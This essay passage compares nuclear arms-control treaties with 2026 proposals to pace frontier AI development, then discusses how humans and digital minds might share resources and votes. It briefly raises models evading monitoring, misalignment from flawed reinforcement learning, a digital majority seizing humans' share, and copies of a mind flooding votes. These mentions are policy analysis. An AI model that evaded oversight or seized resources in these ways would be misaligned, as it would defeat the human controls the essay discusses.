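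Limits between two parties become harder to defend as a third party catches up. The United States left a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019, mainly because it accused Russia of violations, but American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. China's stock of nuclear warheads nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

The rules for bringing a treaty into force also matter. The non-proliferation treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states. It took effect within two years of opening for signature, although France and China did not join until 1992. The test-ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, so any one of them can block it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving nine of the 44 missing and the treaty still not in force. Even so, only North Korea openly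 tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

The treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether has been in force since 2021, but none of its dozens of members has nuclear weapons. Many signatories can put some moral pressure on nuclear-armed states, but a few governments decide the size of the arsenals. It is hard to tell how many more states would have built a bomb without the non-proliferation treaty, because high costs and alliances also held many of them back.

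### What AI developers proposed in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, counted 1,134 signatories at its launch, including chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now. Because the letter committed nobody to anything, the signatures are better evidence of wide concern than of willingness to make sacrifices.

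Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, limits coordinated among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

In November, Amodei outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, admit independent evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block unsafe models, and companies could not use a powerful new model to help build its successors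 for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

OpenAI proposed that developers agree to limits on AI capability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross certain levels of capability until they can monitor AI better. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one.

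### Whose consent each plan needs

Voluntary limits need the consent of every company that could otherwise overtake the rest. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit as the rivals that would have to accept OpenAI's plan. Each could say it would slow down if the others did, and then wait for them to go first. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

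Companies have still sometimes slowed down on their own. NDTV Profit reports that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve their safety and security. The company said this came at a "real competitive cost" and did not know whether its rivals held themselves to similar standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. These steps are evidence that a leading developer can bear a short delay, but not that it could bear a long one.

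The closest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* in Hindustan Times. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It sets no limit on capability, and nobody can enforce it.

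Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A law would require the consent of Congress and the president rather than of each company. It could bind all American developers at once, so no company could hold out for better terms or stay outside while the others comply. Without a law, the government could still help companies coordinate. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants limited exemptions from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat an agreement to slow down as a cartel.

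But companies can still influence legislators, and the president can refuse to sign a bill. WLRN reports in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) that President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's principles but doubted Anthropic's commitment to them. According to Common Dreams, he complained that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one bill, an industry draft that would let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm is imminent.

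A US law also applies only within the United States, so it could require a company in California to wait 90 days but not a company in Beijing.

### How anyone would notice a breach

A limit on capability needs a measure. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any later training, with lower values meaning better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. An industry limit could be set somewhere above that range.

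*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, publishes the company's own figures and explains why a limit based on them would have serious drawbacks. Perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Kaplan illustrates the problem with a comparison of OpenAI models, which IT之家 summarises in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

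| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Score on an index of general capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to cause misaligned behaviour when the training tasks are flawed. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with other evidence, including how well the models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

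Several imperfect measures are harder to game than one, but they also give the parties more to negotiate. Even the single measure is hard to compare across developers, because OpenAI's figures come from its own private code and developers use different training and test data. Pachocki acknowledged these problems. A joint limit would need a shared test that no developer had seen and someone they all trusted to run it. According to IBTimes Australia, the proposal leaves open which safety milestone would lift the limit and who would verify it.

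Outsiders would find it harder to detect a breach of a waiting period than to see a published score. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. The same objection applies to the company's new 14-day wait before a frontier model works on future models. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

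Evaluators with daily access could check such claims, which is why Amodei made them the first step. If each company has its own evaluators, the information about breaches grows with the number of companies. But how much this helps depends on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. The White House accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could probably game a required risk report.

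Counting computer chips seems the closest equivalent to tracking uranium, since large training runs need large data centres. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. But according to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, and many used much less. An agreement that relied on this threshold would miss some of the most capable models, and a lower one would require monitoring many more developers.

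### When followers catch up

A limit that binds only the leaders lets others catch up. According to Amodei's November essay, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each waiting period of two or three months shortened the lead by its full length, and the followers kept their pace, a lead of six to twelve months would last two to six generations of models.

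If the leaders slow down, the followers might slow down too, because they make some of their progress by learning from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow closely, for example by training on American models' outputs or adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

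That conclusion applies to moderate restraint. If the leaders stopped completely at a fixed limit, followers would eventually reach it too, even if they took longer than usual. In the race model, such a pause can reduce safety once the limit is lifted. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with e = 0.5, can sustain a safety level of 0.6, but only 0.2 if a follower narrows the gap to 0.1 during the pause. The pause still helps if developers use it to make precautions easier to take, or if the followers have accepted the same limit by the time it ends.

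Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the problem worse because an agreement can stop a company from releasing its next model but cannot recall copies already downloaded. A release may therefore increase the number of parties able to misuse a model from a few companies to thousands of users, most of whom no agreement could include. Parties that want to restrict a capability would have to agree before the first open-weight developer reaches it, and a lag of several months leaves little time to negotiate.

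In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year while the number of actors building it rises rapidly. They thought that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam also says that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

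This objection fits some proposals better than others. Audits and legal reviews have fixed costs, which a trillion-dollar company can bear more easily than a new one. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers. WLRN describes a bill, the Frontier Act, that would base a developer's duties on its revenue and resources. But a small developer that trains efficiently could then reach a dangerous capability before the rules apply to it.

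A limit on capability constrains the leaders first, and newcomers can grow until they reach it. The leaders would gain more from a rule that froze everyone's relative position, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five recognised nuclear powers. Other states accepted those unequal terms partly because they got security and access to civilian nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement that kept newcomers below the leaders' current capability would probably need to include similar benefits, such as access to the leaders' models.

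Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the waiting periods too short to stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that case-by-case approval would give dangerous development a "stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. If they are right, an agreement could fail in its purpose even if every company consented to it.

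### A small club or a universal treaty

Proposals for agreements between states differ in whom they would include. In June 2026 Amodei suggested a coalition of democracies that would coordinate on AI development, export controls and safety standards, as Ojha summarises in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead an agreement to cap the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking chips. The researchers conceded that the political will did not exist and that better training methods could undermine the limits.

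A small club needs few signatures, and its members can inspect one another closely, as the United States and Russia did. It can also make staying out less attractive, since a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. In the race model, a club is enough if its lead over the best outsider is at least e and everyone knows the size of that lead, because its members can then take full precautions. A lead of 1 equals the progress that members give up by taking full precautions. If that were a year of progress, the club would need to be six months ahead at e = 0.5 and twelve months at e = 1.

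By these figures, a club of democracies might just be able to take full precautions at e = 0.5, but probably not if it and China each regard the other's victory as a disaster. Including China would remove the rival that makes the lead necessary, but it would require much better verification, because Amodei is right that an authoritarian state could break the agreement in secret. So far the two countries have agreed only on modest steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A deeper agreement would also have to survive shifts in power, since a member that moved ahead in secret might soon be strong enough to ignore the others.

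The argument for a universal agreement is that any capable outsider could cause the harm alone, and developers could move to countries that had not signed. However, most states today could not build a frontier model, so their signatures would mainly keep data centres and developers from relocating there. If each of 190 states had a veto, a few would probably hold out for concessions, as could any of the 44 states that must ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty before it takes effect.

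The non-proliferation treaty suggests that an agreement could combine the two by requiring the few states that matter most at the start, taking effect with a modest number of others, and offering benefits to those that join later. Such a treaty would have to expand faster for AI than for nuclear weapons. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Many more parties could afford that, and each would have to join or be kept from obtaining the chips.

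## Coexistence between humans, AI systems and digital populations

A treaty that slowed AI development would not settle how people, AI systems and perhaps very large digital populations could live together afterwards. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that even opponents with very different values usually do better by sharing the future than by fighting over it.

In Tomasik's main example, two movements race to build an AI that would let the winner decide the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the race is worth an expected 50 to each. They could instead agree to keep the large animals and some of every species, and mainly remove the creatures the ecologists care about least,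 such as insects. If each side finds this 60% as good as victory, both get 60 for certain.

The argument assumes that parties with different values would rather have a sure share than gamble on total victory, that they want different enough things that trade can give each most of what it wants, and that they can keep the bargain once they make it.

### A sure share against a gamble

Suppose equally strong parties can either divide 100 galaxies equally or fight a war that ruins ten galaxies and leaves one party with the rest. A party is linear if it values every additional galaxy as much as the last. Other parties may have diminishing returns (here, value equal to the square root of the number of galaxies) or increasing returns (value equal to its square). The table shows the smallest guaranteed share each kind of party would accept instead of fighting.

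| Number of parties | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share, in galaxies | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Acceptable to a linear party | 45 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Acceptable with diminishing returns | 22.5 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Acceptable with increasing returns | 63.6 | 28.5 | 9 |

A linear party gains from compromise only its share of the ten galaxies that war would have ruined, however many parties there are. If war destroyed nothing, a linear party would gain nothing, as Tomasik concedes for linear parties with nothing to trade. A party with diminishing returns gains much more, and its gain grows with the number of rivals. With two parties, an equal share is about twice the minimum it would accept, and with 100 parties, it is more than 100 times the minimum. An extreme case is an egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself. She would almost certainly lose a fight against a million similar rivals,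 but a compromise could satisfy them all.

Parties with increasing returns prefer the gamble of war. Tomasik thinks they are rare, but gives the example of someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size. Among 100 parties, each party of this kind demands nine galaxies not to fight. If the rest have diminishing returns, they can buy off at most eleven such parties, but if the rest have linear returns, they can buy off only one. The lottery that Powell suggests in place of war would suit parties with increasing returns better than fighting.

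Growing wealth could weaken the first premise. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill argue that very rich people will have already satisfied the wants for which extra resources quickly lose value. Their remaining wants may be linear, with each extra unit of resources mattering as much as the last, such as a wish to collect galaxies. People who bargain before they become that rich might therefore be easier to satisfy.

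The premise also doesn't specify equal shares. Tomasik expects compromises to reflect each side's chance of winning. In another version of the example, the ecologists have an 80% chance and the welfarists 20%, and the Nash solution gives them about 88 and 34 respectively. Both gain, but the weaker side gets much less than half of what it wants.

### What trade can add

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a trade between a majority who want a pleasant civilisation close to home and a minority who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all other reachable galaxies, so both would get almost everything they want.

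A compromise can give one party most of what it wants when the other parties' wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose ten equally strong parties divide 100 galaxies, and nine of them need only one each. The tenth, a linear party that values each additional galaxy as much as the last, can then have 91. If two parties are linear, each can have only 46, and if all ten are, each gets ten. When two linear parties value the same galaxies equally, one loses as much as the other gains from any transfer between them, so no transfer can make both better off.

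Parties whose utility is linear in resources can still trade if they value different resources. Tomasik imagines one party that needs metal-rich planets to make paperclips and another that needs stars to power happy simulations. Parties can also look for a use of the same resources that suits both. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might build a society of blissful and wise beings. Similar values can leave less room for such deals. Two believers who want to devote the galaxies to different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

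Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes an upper limit on the gains from compromise. Two parties that value resources linearly and have one galaxy each can at best double their value, by finding a use of both galaxies that is nearly ideal for each. A hundred such parties could in theory gain a hundredfold, but only if one use of all the galaxies were nearly ideal for every party, which seems very unlikely.

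Adding parties helps a compromise when they share a goal that each cares about a little. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each values a galaxy of simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Nobody cares about other people's simulations, but everyone values the civilisations wherever they are. If all million galaxies go to the civilisations, each person gets 1,000 times as much value as from a private galaxy of simulations. With fewer than 1,000 people, the same trade would leave everyone worse off.

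Once the civilisations exist, everyone who values them benefits, including people who contributed nothing, so free-riding threatens the arrangement. A person who switches one galaxy back to simulations gains 1 unit and loses only a thousandth. In another of Forethought's examples, ten billion people with a total of $100 trillion spend 99% of it on the shared good if they can coordinate, and nothing if they cannot. A single ruler with all the money also spends nothing on it. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax. According to the essay, voluntary contracts would probably not be enough, partly because people might alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good and so avoid paying for it.

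The result depends on what people want. Some may spend a fixed fraction of their income on shared goods whatever the price, so coordination would not make them spend more. Others may share no goals.

### Threats, bans and concentrated power

Even a good bargain can fail if parties can profit from threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. Bob then loses whether he pays or refuses. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied such threats in depth, but they think even a small risk of parties carrying them out could remove much of the future's value.

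More parties mean more possible extortionists. If each one takes 1% of what Bob has left, he keeps about 90% after ten demands and 37% after a hundred. Refusing could be worse if the threats are carried out. Suppose parties use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and Bob considers each unit used this way 100 times as bad as an ordinary unit is good. For him, the harm then outweighs everything achieved with the other 99%. Software that can bind itself to carrying out a threat might make threats more credible, and the commitment races described earlier could lead parties to make threats too early.

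A law against extortion would help, but parties that expect to profit from threats have no reason to accept one. If the law required unanimous consent, any of them could block it. Majority rule would let the likely victims outvote them, but it would also let a majority ban things that a minority values highly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which may prohibit some of the best goods available if only pleasure has value. A minority could offer something in return for tolerance, but only if the voting system allows such deals.

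Concentrated power creates the opposite problem of too few parties. If 1% of people hold some valuable moral view and ten rulers are a random sample of the population, there is a 90% chance that none of them holds it. With 100 rulers the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is 0.004%. Real rulers are not a random sample, but a larger group still seems more likely to include someone who will bargain for an unusual view. Also, nobody could make a sole ruler keep promises made on the way to power.

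### Competition that no one controls

With many parties, the outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one wanted. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied is not an evolutionary future, because the parties chose it.

Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Digital minds that work harder or copy themselves more might displace the rest in the same way.

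As the number of parties grows, the time a faster-growing party needs to outgrow all the others combined rises slowly. If 1,000 parties start out equal and one grows 1% a year faster than the others, it will be larger than the rest combined after about 700 years. With a million parties, it needs about 1,400 years, so a thousand times as many parties only doubles the time. A larger group is also more likely to contain a faster-growing party.

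Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so large that parties can ignore their competitors. With the last of these, the number of parties would hardly matter. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage),

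where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions are absent. Someone who puts each at one half must accept a probability of at least one in eight. If the three are equal, each has to be below about 21.5% before this minimum falls under 1%. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, and points out that many practices which seem to be competitive disadvantages, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power, are widespread today. But that freedom may depend on wealth well above subsistence and on technology that changes too fast for competition to select the fittest institutions.

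Parties might coordinate through treaty bots, machines built to enforce an agreement. Each party would have to be sure that nobody had hidden a flaw in the design. In 2015 a programming contest invited entrants to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that appeared to work correctly but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

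Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the less skilled of two parties could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it. With many parties, the least skilled would have to be the designer, since it might not notice a trick hidden in anyone else's design. As the group grows, its least skilled member is less likely to be capable of designing the bot.

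Distance would make enforcement even harder. Tomasik estimates that one round of talks across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, would take 110 million years, and adds that nobody could be sure distant inspectors were safe. Tomasik therefore suggests compromising before anyone sends out the first spacecraft, either by assigning regions to different parties or by sending the same agreed mixture of values everywhere.

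### Parties that can copy themselves

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machines with conscious experiences, desires and the ability to make their own decisions. Such digital minds would add a difficulty that countries and companies do not, because anyone with enough hardware could copy them quickly and exactly. A population that doubled every month would grow from one mind to more than eight billion in 33 months.

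If each member of a group has one vote, a member can gain influence by copying itself. Among 100 voters, one that makes 100 loyal copies raises its share of the votes from 1% to just over 50%. If rival factions all do this, the one that can pay for the most copies wins, so influence depends on wealth even though every vote counts equally. Giving each member a veto has a similar effect, as the joint-bargaining paradox showed. Unlike a false identity on the internet, a copy may be a real mind with claims of its own, so identifying it as a copy does not settle whether it deserves a vote.

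Equal incomes have the same problem. A fund of $100 trillion a year could pay ten billion people $10,000 each. If a trillion digital minds had the same right to it, everyone would get about $99. That might be enough for a mind that runs on cheap hardware, but not for a human. Sharing the fund according to how much good each dollar does would favour the digital minds even more.

A compromise could base each party's influence on its bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right" and offers no guidance to those who want to help the vulnerable. A compromise could also divide everything once among the parties that exist at the start. Copies would have to live on their creator's share, so the creator would gain nothing by copying. But a child or a new mind created later would own only what others gave it. No rule can give every new mind an equal share and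 also stop creators from gaining influence through loyal copies.

### Rules for votes and resources

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. The two philosophers suggest several ways to do this:

- Creators share their own voting power with their copies.
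- Creators post a bond large enough to meet the needs of each new mind.
- Governments limit reproduction through quotas.
- The law restricts the political power of minds that someone mass-produced illegally.

Shulman and Bostrom test fairness by asking what humans would accept for themselves. If people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, because otherwise no welfare system could survive.

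Vote-sharing removes the incentive to flood an election with copies, but if a mind made a million copies, each would have only about a millionth of a vote because of its creator's decision, even if the copies later developed different lives and opinions. Quotas avoid this by limiting the number of copies, but they require inspection of every computer that could run a mind, including privately owned ones. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that report crimes and then delete everything else they saw. Inspection in one country would still not stop a neighbouring country from allowing unlimited copying and growing faster, as Assadi's farmers did.

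Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources. Humans could get everything, digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently could get everything, or the digital minds could get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On a view that counts only total well-being, the last policy is almost as good as giving everything to the digital minds. For ordinary humans, it may also be at least 90% as good as having everything, since even 0.01% of that future's wealth would far exceed what people own today. This second comparison holds only for people who get diminishing returns from wealth, because someone who values galaxies linearly would get only 0.01% of the value of having them all.

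Bostrom and Shulman later suggested higher minimums, such as 10% of all resources for existing humanity. They also proposed that each person get at least a quadrillionth of all resources, which totals 0.001% for ten billion people.

Humans and digital minds could agree in advance on how to divide resources, but the digital majority might later take the humans' share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. They acknowledge that shaping a mind to consent may be objectionable, just as it might be for parents to engineer their children's loyalties.

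*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two claims: that one digital mind may benefit more from resources than any human, and that digital minds may outweigh humans because there are so many of them. Quotas limit the number of digital minds, but not the strength of a single enormous mind's claim, which could exceed that of a whole city. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects more broadly that the proposals are too conservative and adapt human-rights ideas to a world in which their basic concepts may no longer apply. For example, giving each person one vote requires a way to determine what counts as one person.

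### Mattering and being able to bargain

Whether a digital mind matters morally is a different question from whether it can bargain. A trading program with money and a credible threat could be a party to an agreement even if it felt nothing. Chickens can probably suffer but cannot negotiate, and humans slaughter about 200 million of them a day.

Many philosophers base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) offer an alternative based on John Rawls's political philosophy, in which being a person requires a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that a machine could in principle have both without being sentient. They do not think that current AI systems do, and they expect such machines to exist only if developers deliberately design them.

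A person, in the sense used here, has claims on others even if it lacks the power to press them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour recognising artificial persons, but not giving them exactly the same rights as humans, because artificial persons might differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to survive and why they cooperate. Recognising a system as a person would not by itself give it any bargaining power, nor would having such power make it a person.

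Minds that matter morally but cannot bargain depend on the bargaining parties to protect them. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about digital beings that developers design never to complain, because such beings could not campaign for themselves as oppressed human groups have done. If protecting them takes few resources, even a small minority that cares about them could pay the others to treat them well. Such a minority is more likely to exist when there are more bargainers, but its concern would also give extortionists a reason to threaten those minds.
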